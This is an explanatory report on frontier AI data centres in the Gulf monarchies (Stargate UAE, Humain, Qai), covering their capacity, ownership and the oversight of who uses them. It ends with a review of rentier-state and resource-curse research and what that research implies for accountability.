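# Frontier AI computing in the Gulf oil states and what rentier politics implies for oversight

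## What is being built in the Gulf, who owns it and what oversight would mean

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf are building some of the largest AI data centres planned outside the United States. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar get much of their public income from oil and gas. Companies that their governments or ruling families control are now spending part of that income on American chips, usually with American partners. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) describes the spending as a hedge against the day when crude oil brings in less money and influence.

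Political scientists call a country a rentier state when it lives mainly on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, rather than on taxes from its own people. For fifty years they have argued over whether such income makes governments harder to hold to account. The debate now matters for AI because somebody has to know who uses a large computing site and for what, keep it secure, and be able to stop it. In the Gulf, that responsibility could fall to the host government, a foreign government, an American company, or no one.

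### Chips, clusters and megawatts

Compute is the processing power used for AI. It comes from specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A data centre houses, powers and cools the chips. A cluster is a group of many chips linked to work on one job.

A cluster can be used for training or inference. Training builds a model over weeks or months, as the chips process huge quantities of text and other data. They adjust the billions of numbers, known as weights, that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference means running the finished model each time a user asks a question or sets it a task. Training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable of its time, takes the newest chips, tightly linked, and a large, steady supply of power. Inference can more easily be spread over smaller sites, and placing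 them near users reduces delay.

The usual measure of a site's size is electrical power, because owners seldom publish how many chips they have. Every chip needs electricity and cooling, and cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. The research group Epoch AI uses these images, along with permits and company statements, to estimate "IT power", the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. The estimates are rough, with about four in five falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average, as a point of comparison. A thousand megawatts is one gigawatt (GW).

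Measuring capacity in megawatts also misses improvements in the chips. Epoch AI therefore gives a second figure in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The two measures can differ considerably, as they do for the largest Emirati project.

### The UAE–US AI Campus

The UAE and the United States announced the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a plan for 5 GW of data centres on ten square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. G42, an Emirati AI company, builds the campus, and American companies help operate it. The two governments reserved the computing for American "hyperscalers" (large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other approved cloud providers. At full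 size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Only one part of this, Stargate UAE, has a firm design. It is a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI and the first foreign site of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI runs with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts its cost at $30 billion, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts it at $37.9 billion.

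By early December 2026, Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW, but they were not yet running. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the facility was entering commissioning, the testing done before real work begins, while crews mobilised for the next phase. Epoch AI still listed 0 MW in operation on 18 November. Its median estimate for completion of the full gigawatt is January 2028, but that date is uncertain because the most recent satellite image behind it is a year old and shows no third building under construction. The other 4 GW have no public timetable, and since Iran's strikes on the Gulf in 2026, Emirati planners have leaned towards spreading them across the country.

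The first phase in Abu Dhabi will have about a sixth of the power capacity of the largest AI data centre now operating, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. From September into early November 2026 its ranking listed the site at 946 MW, by then just behind a 1,037 MW Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI developer Anthropic.

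Epoch AI puts the first phase of Stargate UAE, 200 MW, at roughly 253,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of the record for a single site. That would briefly have made it the world's largest site in the spring of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site had 200,000 H100-equivalents that February and 300,000 in June. The record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a site of that size now ranks well down the list of the largest sites.

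The full gigawatt should come to about 2 million H100-equivalents, eight times the computing capacity of the first phase using five times the power, because later buildings will get better chips. A gigawatt site would rank third in the world today but probably won't make the top five by 2028, when Epoch AI expects at least five American sites to be at least 1.5 times as large. The largest of these, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, is expected to reach 2,263 MW. The headline figure of 5 GW is more than double that, but it describes a collection of separately owned and operated data centres, as Alexander (2026) notes in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, so it is a poor guide to the size of any one cluster.

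### Humain in Saudi Arabia, Qai in Qatar

Saudi Arabia has put its AI computing plans into one company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 with money from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain is aiming for 1.9 GW of AI computing by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock 2026). The 2030 target is about four times the 467 MW capacity of all data centres in Saudi Arabia in early 2026.

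The targets are in gigawatts, but most of the contracts are for tens of megawatts. Humain's first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were to have 100 MW each and open in early 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. In October 2026 it sought builders for another 100 MW in Riyadh, at about $1 billion, and agreed with Nvidia on 84 MW more. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) mentions an option to double the Riyadh project. In November Humain borrowed up to $667 million from a state infrastructure fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog and not a strong source, divides the loan between chips for about 25 MW and grid connections for 1 GW. If that is right, Saudi Arabia is paying for grid capacity well before it has the computers to use it. Humain has also started on the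 groundwork for a 6 GW campus in east Riyadh, and MEED dates the tender for its infrastructure to May 2026.

Qatar came later, when its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, launched an AI infrastructure company called Qai in December 2025. Qai promptly agreed to a $20 billion joint venture with a fund of the Canadian investor Brookfield. Alexander infers from the sum that the partners intend to build several gigawatts of capacity. Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain have AI strategies but nothing on this scale.

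### Who owns what

| Body | What it does | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | Builds the UAE–US AI Campus; probably owns the chips in Stargate UAE | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs it; Mubadala (an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund), Microsoft and the American investor Silver Lake hold stakes |
| Khazna (UAE) | Develops Stargate UAE; operates most of the UAE's data centres | G42 and MGX |
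| MGX (UAE) | Invests in AI developers and data centres, at home and abroad | Mubadala and G42 founded it; Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Builds data centres and rents out computing; develops Arabic models | PIF, with the state oil company Aramco as a minority partner |
| Qai (Qatar) | Invests in AI infrastructure | Qatar Investment Authority |

The Emirati rows are all linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, the brother of the UAE's president and the country's national security adviser. He chairs G42, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and MGX, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX among top investors in new U.S. TikTok*. He also chairs the state council on AI. An Emirati agency that wanted to inspect a G42 cluster would therefore be inspecting a company chaired by the national security adviser. Saudi Arabia's arrangement is simpler, with a state fund holding most of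 a state company, but there too the owner of the clusters is hard to distinguish from the government that might regulate them.

Aramco's share is the least certain entry in the table. It agreed non-binding terms for a minority stake in October 2025, and Nexithon Technologies now puts the stake at 49 per cent. G42's ownership may change too. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42's leaders have explored selling more than half of the business to American firms so that it can keep buying chips.

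American companies have different roles in these projects. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025), G42 pays for the buildings at Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the networking and security equipment, and SoftBank is a partner. Microsoft has no announced part in Stargate UAE, but it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board. Emiratis therefore own the land and probably the chips at Stargate UAE, American staff run the machines, and OpenAI owns the models on them, so each party could see or stop something that the others could not.

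*The Landlord Question*, Marks's analysis for a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, compares Saudi Arabia to a landlord who provides the building and the power while the tenant brings chips, models and customers. The comparison is useful but slightly too simple, since Humain borrows to buy chips of its own.

### Training or inference?

Very little frontier training, and quite possibly none, happens in the Gulf today. There is no public record of a frontier model whose main training run took place there. Gulf institutions have produced models, such as the Emirati Falcon series and Humain's Arabic-language ALLaM, but these are not at the frontier.

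Marks calls the announced training partnerships "thin" and finds the volume of inference contracts substantially larger. Marks gives two reasons for the difference. American developers have committed most of their training to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the chip company Broadcom through 2027, leaving only marginal runs to place elsewhere. It is also unclear whose laws would govern the weights of a model that an American company trained on Saudi soil.

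The main exception on paper is a November 2025 agreement between Humain and xAI, now SpaceXAI, for a Saudi site of 500 MW or more. The first cluster would have about 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for training future versions of the Grok model, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Analytics India Magazine describes the deal as a framework agreement, which is well short of a working cluster. If each chip does the work of two or three H100s, the cluster would have around 3 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. That is enough for experiments or one stage of a larger project, but far too little to match the biggest training runs.

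The partners' statements about Stargate UAE suggest that it will be used for inference. The Abu Dhabi government promised "low latency inferencing" in its announcement, which Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* quotes. Short delays matter to people waiting for an answer but hardly at all to a training run. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, talked of connecting every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. For other sites, the intended use is unknown. Of the 84 MW that Humain agreed with Nvidia in October 2026, 50 MW are for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. The first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, is Nebius, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius is a cloud company that rents computing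 to others, so the final users there may be several steps removed from Humain.

Much of the debate over Gulf computing is therefore about the future. But inference sites still pose risks, and their purpose can change. The GB300 chips meant for Abu Dhabi can train models as well as run them, and satellite images would not show a switch from one to the other. Developers also do a growing share of training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, which mostly consists of running the model. Any site that serves a model to users must also hold its weights, though the owner could keep its best models at home.

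### Four functions of oversight

Oversight here means the ability of outsiders to know what a cluster is doing, check it, secure it and stop it. People who argue about the Gulf often have only one of these four functions in mind. Separating them helps because a site can do well on one and badly on another. For example, every chip may be at its recorded location even though nobody has examined the model running on it.

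Chip controls cover who may buy chips and who may use them afterwards. Use is harder to control, because a customer can rent a chip in Riyadh from anywhere in the world. Humain has said that it will not build on Chinese technology, but Marks points out that this would not stop a Chinese company from renting Humain's American chips. Officials call it diversion when controlled chips, or the use of them, pass to a buyer whom the rules exclude. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, is the main authority. Its tools include licences and checks on customers. G42 has agreed to build a monitoring system so that American officials can see whether anyone is using its clusters in breach of the rules.

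Safety checks on training test whether the model itself is dangerous, whoever owns the chips. Someone other than the team building the model would have to know that a large run was under way, test the model as it developed, and have the legal authority and practical means to halt the run. In the Gulf, that could be the developer's own safety staff, the operator of the cluster, the host state or the US government. Marks finds no settled answer to what would happen if Washington demanded disclosure of a model trained in Saudi Arabia and Riyadh refused.

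Public accountability depends on whether people outside the deal, including citizens, foreign residents, legislators, courts and the press, can find out what a site is for and make someone answer for it. Alexander reports that local campaigns in the United States have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres, largely over electricity bills. The Gulf has no such resistance, partly because the state subsidises household electricity and partly because political protest is rare. Alexander counts this as an advantage for builders, but it also removes one of the ways the public learns about such projects. The disclosure that does exist tends to come from dealings abroad. PIF reports its American shareholdings because US regulators require it, and Humain would have to publish audited accounts if it goes ahead with a planned listing in Riyadh and New York.

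Security means protection against theft, intrusion, sabotage and physical attack. The weights of a frontier model may fit on a small number of storage drives, and a thief who gets them can use the model without the cluster or the company that trained it. The data centres are also exposed to physical attack. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map.

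## The view that oil revenue makes a state hard to hold to account

A government that taxes its people has to deal with people who want to know where their money went, while one that sells oil to foreigners can build roads, pay soldiers and buy AI chips without asking its own population for much. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists and Middle East specialists drew on the histories of Iran and the Arab oil states to argue that oil income therefore makes rulers less answerable to the people they rule. Later researchers tested this argument on data from more than a hundred countries. All of this work predates plans for gigawatt-scale AI computing, so applying it to a cluster in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh requires further inference.

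### Income from abroad, paid to the state

Rent, in economics, is income well above the cost of producing something. Gulf crude costs little to pump but sells at the world price, and most of the difference is rent. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, begins with Adam Smith's point that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from them. When the price of crude jumps, an oil government can grow much richer without anyone in the country working harder.

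According to Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, economists of the early twentieth century used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to foreign governments. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in *The Patterns and Problems of Economic Development in Rentier States* (1970), a study of Iran. For Mahdavy, a rentier state is one that regularly receives large rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". These rents include oil revenue, Egypt's Suez Canal fees and Syria's pipeline royalties. Mahdavy also found that oil exports had little connection with the rest of the local economy, so a government could get rich from them while farms and factories changed little.

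The argument depends on the rent coming from abroad. Rent collected inside a country must come out of somebody else's production, so a large class of landlords needs a productive class to support it. Rent from abroad can support an economy that produces little else. Beblawi therefore makes external origin one of four defining features of a rentier state. The other three are that rent predominates in the economy (a matter of judgement, he admits), that only a few people help generate it while the majority distribute or spend it, and that the government is its main recipient. A country that lives on tourism is not a rentier state, even though its customers are foreign, because much of the population works for the money.

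The Arab oil states of the mid-1980s easily met the definition of a rentier state. By Beblawi's figures, oil accounted for more than 90 per cent of government revenue and at least 95 per cent of exports, but employed 2 or 3 per cent of the labour force.

Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi's co-editor, spelled out the political consequence in *Allocation vs. Production States* (1987). A production state lives on taxes from its own economy, so it needs that economy to grow and its people to pay. An allocation state gets its money from abroad, and its main job at home is to distribute it. Luciani's argument depends on a familiar account of how parliaments arose in England and France, where kings who wanted taxes had to concede some say over how they spent them. On his argument, a ruler who never has to ask for money has no need to make that bargain. Beblawi similarly describes an oil state's budget as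 one-sided, because it promises spending but levies virtually no taxes. "With virtually no taxes", he writes, citizens are "far less demanding" about political participation.

Beblawi also notes that because the state hands out land, jobs, contracts and licences, the way to get rich is to be close to it, and officials are closest. He found no clear sense in the Gulf that holding public office and running a private business might conflict. Some ministers registered companies in the names of sons or brothers. The practice was most conspicuous in Saudi Arabia and least so in Kuwait. Foreign firms could sell only through local agents, and a foreigner who wanted to practise a trade needed a *kafil*, a citizen who lent his name in return for a share of the proceeds. The foreign workers who did most of the productive work had no political standing, which removed another group that might have made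 demands.

The weakest part of this case is Beblawi's claim that oil produces a "rentier mentality", in which people stop connecting reward with work. He supports it mostly with anecdotes about speculators and idle civil servants. The argument about taxes and budgets doesn't rely on this claim, because people can work hard and still have little leverage over a government that doesn't depend on their money.

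The historical evidence on taxes is mixed. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had financed them. In Jordan, Laurie Brand found that pressure for representation grew as foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. John Waterbury disagreed with this reasoning, arguing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but very little pressure for democracy. If so, removing taxes would remove a source of unrest but not a source of accountability.

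### Does oil hinder democracy?

Cases from the Gulf could not settle the matter, because nearly every government in the region was authoritarian, with oil or without. Ross therefore looked for the same pattern worldwide, using 2,183 yearly observations from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. His measure of democracy runs from 0 (a perfect autocracy) to 10 (a full democracy) and reflects how a country chooses its chief executive and what constrains that person in office. For oil he used the value of fuel exports as a share of the economy. In simplified form, the equation is:

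Democracy(t) = a + b₁·Oil(t−5) + b₂·Minerals(t−5) + b₃·log Income(t−5) + b₄·Islam + b₅·OECD + b₆·Democracy(t−5) + year effects

Here t is the year, and the five-year lag makes it less likely that the regime causes the oil dependence rather than the reverse. The equation includes income because richer countries tend to be more democratic. The Muslim share of the population controls for religion, and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich Western countries, controls for other ways the West differs. The country's own score five years earlier stands in for its history, so the equation in effect estimates what raises or lowers a country's score over five years. Year effects absorb events such as the end of the Cold War.

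Oil dependence had a clear negative effect on democracy scores. A rise of one standard deviation, about 14 per cent of GDP, was associated with a fall of 0.49 points. A country as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because crops yield little rent, most of the money goes to private growers, and farming employs many people.

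The estimated effect is much smaller in countries that are already rich. Ross gives the example of a country of twenty million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. If income per head starts at $800, the democracy score falls by 0.93 points in five years. If it starts at $8,000, the score falls by only 0.16, mainly because the same field makes up a much smaller share of a larger economy. Each extra barrel also has less effect in a country that already exports a lot of oil. On these estimates, a new stream of income from computing would change the politics of a rich Gulf monarchy very little, even if it behaved exactly like oil. The kind of state that decades of oil have already helped to form matters more for oversight.

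Even that effect may be smaller in the Gulf than the worldwide figure suggests. When Ross added a variable for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the oil effect shrank by about 60 per cent, though it remained statistically significant. In that model, being on the peninsula lowered the predicted score by 3.7 points, while oil lowered it by only about 0.6 points at Kuwait's level of oil dependence. Most of the region's shortfall was therefore associated with being on the peninsula rather than with oil itself, though the two are so closely correlated that the division is imprecise. Still, history, monarchy and foreign protection may each explain part of what people usually blame on oil.

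A more serious problem appears in a footnote, where Ross reports that oil is no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects test, which compares each country only with itself over time. The same happens to nearly every other variable. The main result therefore depends largely on comparisons between countries, which may differ in ways the equation doesn't capture. Later critics argued this point forcefully.

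### Taxes, soldiers and jobs

Ross also investigated three ways oil might have this effect. The first, which he calls the rentier effect, is that low taxes remove a reason to demand accountability, patronage buys off discontent, and a large state leaves little room for independent associations. The second, the repression effect, is that oil money pays for soldiers and police. The third, the modernisation effect, is that a country gets rich without the changes that usually accompany wealth, such as a workforce in skilled, specialised jobs with the confidence and bargaining power to organise.

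To test an explanation, he added a measure of it to the equation and checked whether the oil effect shrank. If oil works by keeping taxes low, for example, adding taxes to the equation should shrink the oil effect.

Taxes accounted for more of the oil effect than government spending or the size of government did. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, by about 0.2 points for every ten percentage points of revenue, and controlling for taxes reduced the oil effect by 17 per cent. The tax effect appeared with a lag of one year but faded at two or three, so Ross concludes that people respond to a tax rise at once or not at all. Higher government spending was associated with less democracy, and its effect lasted longer, but it accounted for only 7 per cent of the oil effect. The size of government, a rough measure of the crowding out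 of independent groups, accounted for none of it.

The evidence for the repression effect is weaker. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, and military spending was weakly associated with less democracy. But controlling for military spending reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 6 per cent, and oil wealth was not associated with having more soldiers. Ross had no measure of spending on internal security, which is the argument's main concern, and military budgets also pay for defence against foreign enemies.

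The modernisation results are harder to interpret because the data on jobs covered only about 76 countries, mostly richer and more democratic than the full sample. More industrial jobs were associated with more democracy, but education, life expectancy and city living made no measurable difference. Ross calls the evidence on all three mechanisms "suggestive, not conclusive". The tax argument has the strongest support, but most of the oil effect remains unexplained, and a 17 per cent share is modest for rentier theory's central idea.

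### Why a ruler might want a free press, and why oil changes that

Democracy scores reflect elections and constraints on the executive, but they don't directly measure whether anyone can find out what the government is doing. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) take up that question in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*. They argue that although every dictator dislikes free media, quite a few dictatorships tolerate a partly free press because the ruler also needs the information it provides.

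An earlier version, *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007), sets out the reasoning as a game between a ruler, officials and citizens. The ruler chooses a policy, and officials carry it out. Public services are good only if the policy is right and the officials work hard. A competent ruler always chooses the right policy, while an inept one does so only some of the time. Officials would rather not make the effort. The ruler can see how the economy as a whole is doing but not which officials worked hard, so he can't reward or punish them without another source of information.

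The ruler could monitor his officials through a secret service that reports only to him, which keeps bad news private. But an official who has failed can bribe the agents to leave the failure out of their report, and preventing such bribes costs money. The ruler could also let the press report freely. This would give him better information, because no official can bribe every newspaper, but everyone else would read it too.

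Publication matters because it lets citizens coordinate. In the model, each person sees only their own income, which depends partly on luck. After a bad year, they can't tell whether the government failed or whether their neighbours are equally unhappy, and nobody wants to revolt alone. When a newspaper reports that a policy has failed, everyone learns it at the same time and knows that the others have too, so they can act together. In the model's equilibrium, the ruler falls whenever the press reports a failed policy.

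While he stays in power, the ruler collects this much in each period:

τ·A + R − payments to officials and agents

The ruler taxes the output of the ordinary economy, A, at rate τ and also receives resource income, R, which costs nothing to produce. A free press raises A by keeping officials at work, but it also raises the risk of a revolt. The ruler therefore weighs a gain in tax revenue against a greater chance of losing power, and with it both taxes and resource income for good.

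A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of oil. Suppose a free press would improve administration enough to bring in an extra $5 billion a year but would raise the ruler's chance of losing power that year by ten percentage points. If his future in office is worth $40 billion to him, the added risk costs him $4 billion on average, so he gains by allowing a free press. If oil raises the value of his future in office to $200 billion, the same risk costs him $20 billion. Better administration still brings in only $5 billion, so he will censor the press.

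In this argument, the harm comes from what the ruler stands to lose, which distinguishes it from the claim that oil buys people off. It doesn't require an oil-rich ruler to be crueller than a poor one, or his subjects to be content. Egorov and colleagues add that censoring the press is less useful to a ruler in a more democratic country, where the truth is more likely to get out anyway. Oil should therefore do the most damage to the press in dictatorships.

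Egorov and colleagues use examples to show how a lack of information harms a government. Local authorities in China had information about SARS, the respiratory disease, in November 2002 but did little until late March 2003. When the World Health Organization issued a global warning that month, the propaganda department forbade the Chinese media to report it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, became more open after the oil price collapsed in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost*, or openness, took hold on a large scale in 1987. Egorov and colleagues present the timing as a hint rather than proof, which is fair, since Gorbachev had other reasons for reform.

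For a wider test, Egorov and colleagues compared changes in press freedom with changes in oil wealth across countries. The 2007 version uses press freedom scores from Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders, and figures on reserves and production from the oil company BP. It controls for income, democracy, the size of government and other factors, and includes country fixed effects, which Ross's result had not survived with its significance intact. The published article reports that the press is less free in oil-rich economies, especially non-democratic ones. The 2007 version finds no such relationship in mature democracies.

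The 2007 version estimates that media freedom falls by 0.4 points for every 10 per cent increase in oil reserves. Because the calculation uses the logarithm of reserves, doubling them would lower the score by about three points on Freedom House's 100-point scale. The published article superseded that estimate, so it is useful mainly as an indication of scale. An effect of that size would not turn a free press into a controlled one, but it could add up to a real gap between two countries with very different reserves.

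The press freedom findings are better evidence about oversight than the democracy regressions, partly because they survive the stricter test of comparing each country with itself and partly because they concern information directly. But that test relies on countries where both oil wealth and press freedom changed. A monarchy that controls its newspapers tightly whether oil revenue is high or low adds little to the estimate, so most of the evidence must come from outside the Gulf.

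### Why the economic harm depends on institutions

The resource curse is the broader claim that large resource income tends to harm a country's economy, institutions or peace. Norway and Botswana grew rich on resources while Nigeria did not, which is a difficulty for the economic part of the claim. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik offered an explanation in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006).

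In Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's model, ambitious people choose between producing things and what the economists call grabbing, which means using influence, corruption or force to capture a share of resource income. Where the law is weak, grabbing pays better than production, so more oil draws talent out of business and into the contest over oil money, and the country can end up poorer than before. The same oil adds to national income if the law is strong enough that people gain most by producing. When the economists let the effect of resources on growth vary with the quality of institutions, they found that the harm shrank as institutions improved and disappeared in the best-governed countries.

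Their measure of institutions covers things like the rule of law, corruption and the risk that a government will seize property or break a contract. A government can do well on all of these without answering to its own citizens. A Gulf state could honour its agreement with an American cloud company, run its data centres well and profit from them without the public learning anything about what ran inside. Treating investors well is therefore poor evidence that a host government is accountable, and a government that discloses little may still be well run.

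### Predictions for a state that hosts frontier AI

The scholars named in the table below made the general claims, but none of them wrote about AI, so the middle column is inference. The last column gives an outcome that would count against each prediction. The list would be the same whether or not income from renting out chips counts as rent in the rentier sense, because oil already makes these countries rentier states.

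| General claim in the literature | Inference for a state that hosts AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People who pay virtually no tax demand less of their government (Beblawi; partial statistical support from Ross) | Citizens, local firms and advisory assemblies will seldom ask who uses a cluster or what it costs | Domestic pressure gets a list of customers or a full account of costs published, with no foreign regulator or investor requiring it |
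| Oil-rich autocracies allow less press freedom (Egorov and colleagues) | Local journalists will rarely be the first to report a misuse, fault or security failure at a site | Outlets in the host country repeatedly break such stories |
| Public office and private business overlap (Beblawi) | The family that owns or chairs the operators will also control their regulators | A regulator led from outside that family publishes a ruling against a state-backed operator and enforces it |
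| Oil states spend money abroad to avoid trouble (Beblawi) | Hosts will use investments in foreign AI companies and projects partly to secure protection | The investments track expected profit alone, whatever the host needs from the foreign government at the time |

A Gulf state's silence about a data centre is weak evidence for the prediction about disclosure, because an autocracy without oil might be just as silent. Alexander attributes the lack of local resistance in the Gulf to subsidised electricity and the rarity of protest. Rentier theory predicts the subsidy, but fear alone could explain why protest is rare. It would be a better test if a Gulf government cut the subsidy or introduced a tax to help pay for its AI programme. On Ross's estimates, any new demand for an account of the spending should appear within about a year. If people paid more and still didn't demand one, the tax argument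 would look wrong for these countries, as Waterbury thought it was for the region.

In the model of the press, the ruler tolerates journalists because he needs to know whether his officials are doing their jobs. At a data centre such as Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, the American staff or a hired auditor could tell the owners what was going wrong. Because these reports would go to the owners and not to the public, they would give the ruler much of what the secret service provides in the model, probably with less risk of bribery. A Gulf host may therefore accept a good deal of technical inspection and still allow almost no press reporting. Nor does the model give any reason to expect the UAE to turn away American officials who want to check its chips, as long as their findings stay confidential.

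The prediction about regulators fits the UAE, where Sheikh Tahnoun chairs G42, MGX and the state council on AI. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because anyone who applies it now already knows about his positions. It also doesn't show that oil is responsible, since ruling families in poor monarchies hold offices and businesses too. What regulators do when something goes wrong would be more informative. Beblawi found large differences between Gulf states in how far office and business mixed, and a Saudi or Qatari regulator that acted publicly against Humain or Qai would show that oil-rich states still have a choice in how they regulate.

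The prediction about spending abroad goes furthest beyond the original theory. Beblawi was writing about aid from the Gulf to other Arab governments, which he thought served much the same purpose as handouts at home: "to buy allegiance or rather avoid trouble". After Egypt made peace with Israel, the oil states stopped supporting it and shifted their money to Iraq, Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organization, all more likely to cause them difficulties. The payments didn't always work. Kuwait and the UAE suffered attacks and bombings at home, which Beblawi links to the ruling parties of Iraq and Syria, and chose to overlook them. A stake in an American AI company would be a payment towards a protector rather than to neighbours who might do harm and, unlike the aid, it might make a profit. The inference is plausible, but the size of an investment can't confirm it. That would take evidence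 that money moved when a Gulf government needed something from Washington, or that Washington gave something in return.

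## The view that the resource curse is a poor guide to the Gulf monarchies

All these predictions assume that oil income changes the way a government rules. But oil states might have stayed authoritarian even without oil, for older reasons such as their colonial past. Ross's comparison of countries could not rule this out, and the oil effect he found was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), a much larger study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, relied on comparing each country with itself and found no general harm to democracy from oil or other minerals.

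### Comparing a country with itself

Researchers who compare countries can also mistake an effect for a cause. A government that drives away other industries will depend more on oil because little else survives.

A fixed-effects model gives each country its own baseline. Anything about the country that never changes, such as its geography or colonial history, becomes part of the baseline and drops out of the comparison. The question is then whether Venezuela is less democratic when it earns more from oil than when it earns less. Answering it takes a long record, so Haber and Menaldo collected data for the years 1800 to 2006. Their main model covers 163 countries and scores democracy from 0 to 100. In simplified form it is:

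Change in democracy(t) = a·Democracy(t−1) + b·Oil(t−1) + c·Change in oil(t) + controls + country effect + year effect

Oil here means the value of production per head, in thousands of dollars. The coefficient a is negative, which means that a country's score tends to drift back towards its own normal level. If oil harms democracy, b should be negative too, because more oil would lower that level. The long-run effect of oil is −b/a. Haber and Menaldo estimated b at +0.055 and a at −0.087, so each extra thousand dollars of oil per head goes with a score about 0.6 points higher in the long run, a tiny effect and the opposite of what a resource curse would produce.

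Haber and Menaldo also looked at 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight of them and rise in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They accept that oil may have propped up particular rulers, but they reject the resource curse as a general law.

Their method has a serious weakness when applied to the Gulf. Saudi Arabia has been at the bottom of this democracy scale for as long as it has had a score, so oil could not have pushed it any lower. Comparing the kingdom with its own past can show that oil did not make it autocratic, which few rentier theorists believed anyway, but not whether it would have stayed autocratic without oil.

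### What changed when governments took over the oil

The main reply, Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014), used Haber and Menaldo's own data and argued that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per head before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept much of the rent. Then the producing countries renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate the paper cites, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Rentier theory is about what rulers do with such money, so adding 170 years in which few of them had any will make the effect look weaker.

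Their other objection concerns the 53 countries. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, and Haber and Menaldo took this as evidence against a curse. But countries without oil became much more democratic in the same period, so oil may still have slowed democratization in the states that had it.

The simplest evidence is the rate at which countries became democracies. Between 1940 and 1980 it was about 1.7 per cent a year, whether or not they had oil. From 1981 to 2002 it was 3.7 per cent for countries without significant oil and 1.6 per cent for producers. For producers with more than $500 of oil income per head, the rate was 0.7 per cent, against 3.5 per cent for everyone else. At those last two rates, about one in seven major producers would become a democracy over 22 years, compared with just over half of the other countries.

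Andersen and Ross then allow oil's effect to differ before and after a chosen year. With the break at 1980, the later effect is negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It becomes statistically significant when they put the break at 1982 or later, and larger when they measure it over five years instead of one. In their preferred model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers the democracy score over five years by one point with a break at 1980 and by 4.7 points with a break at 1984. Even with the 1984 break, they calculate that oil explains only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores among authoritarian producers.

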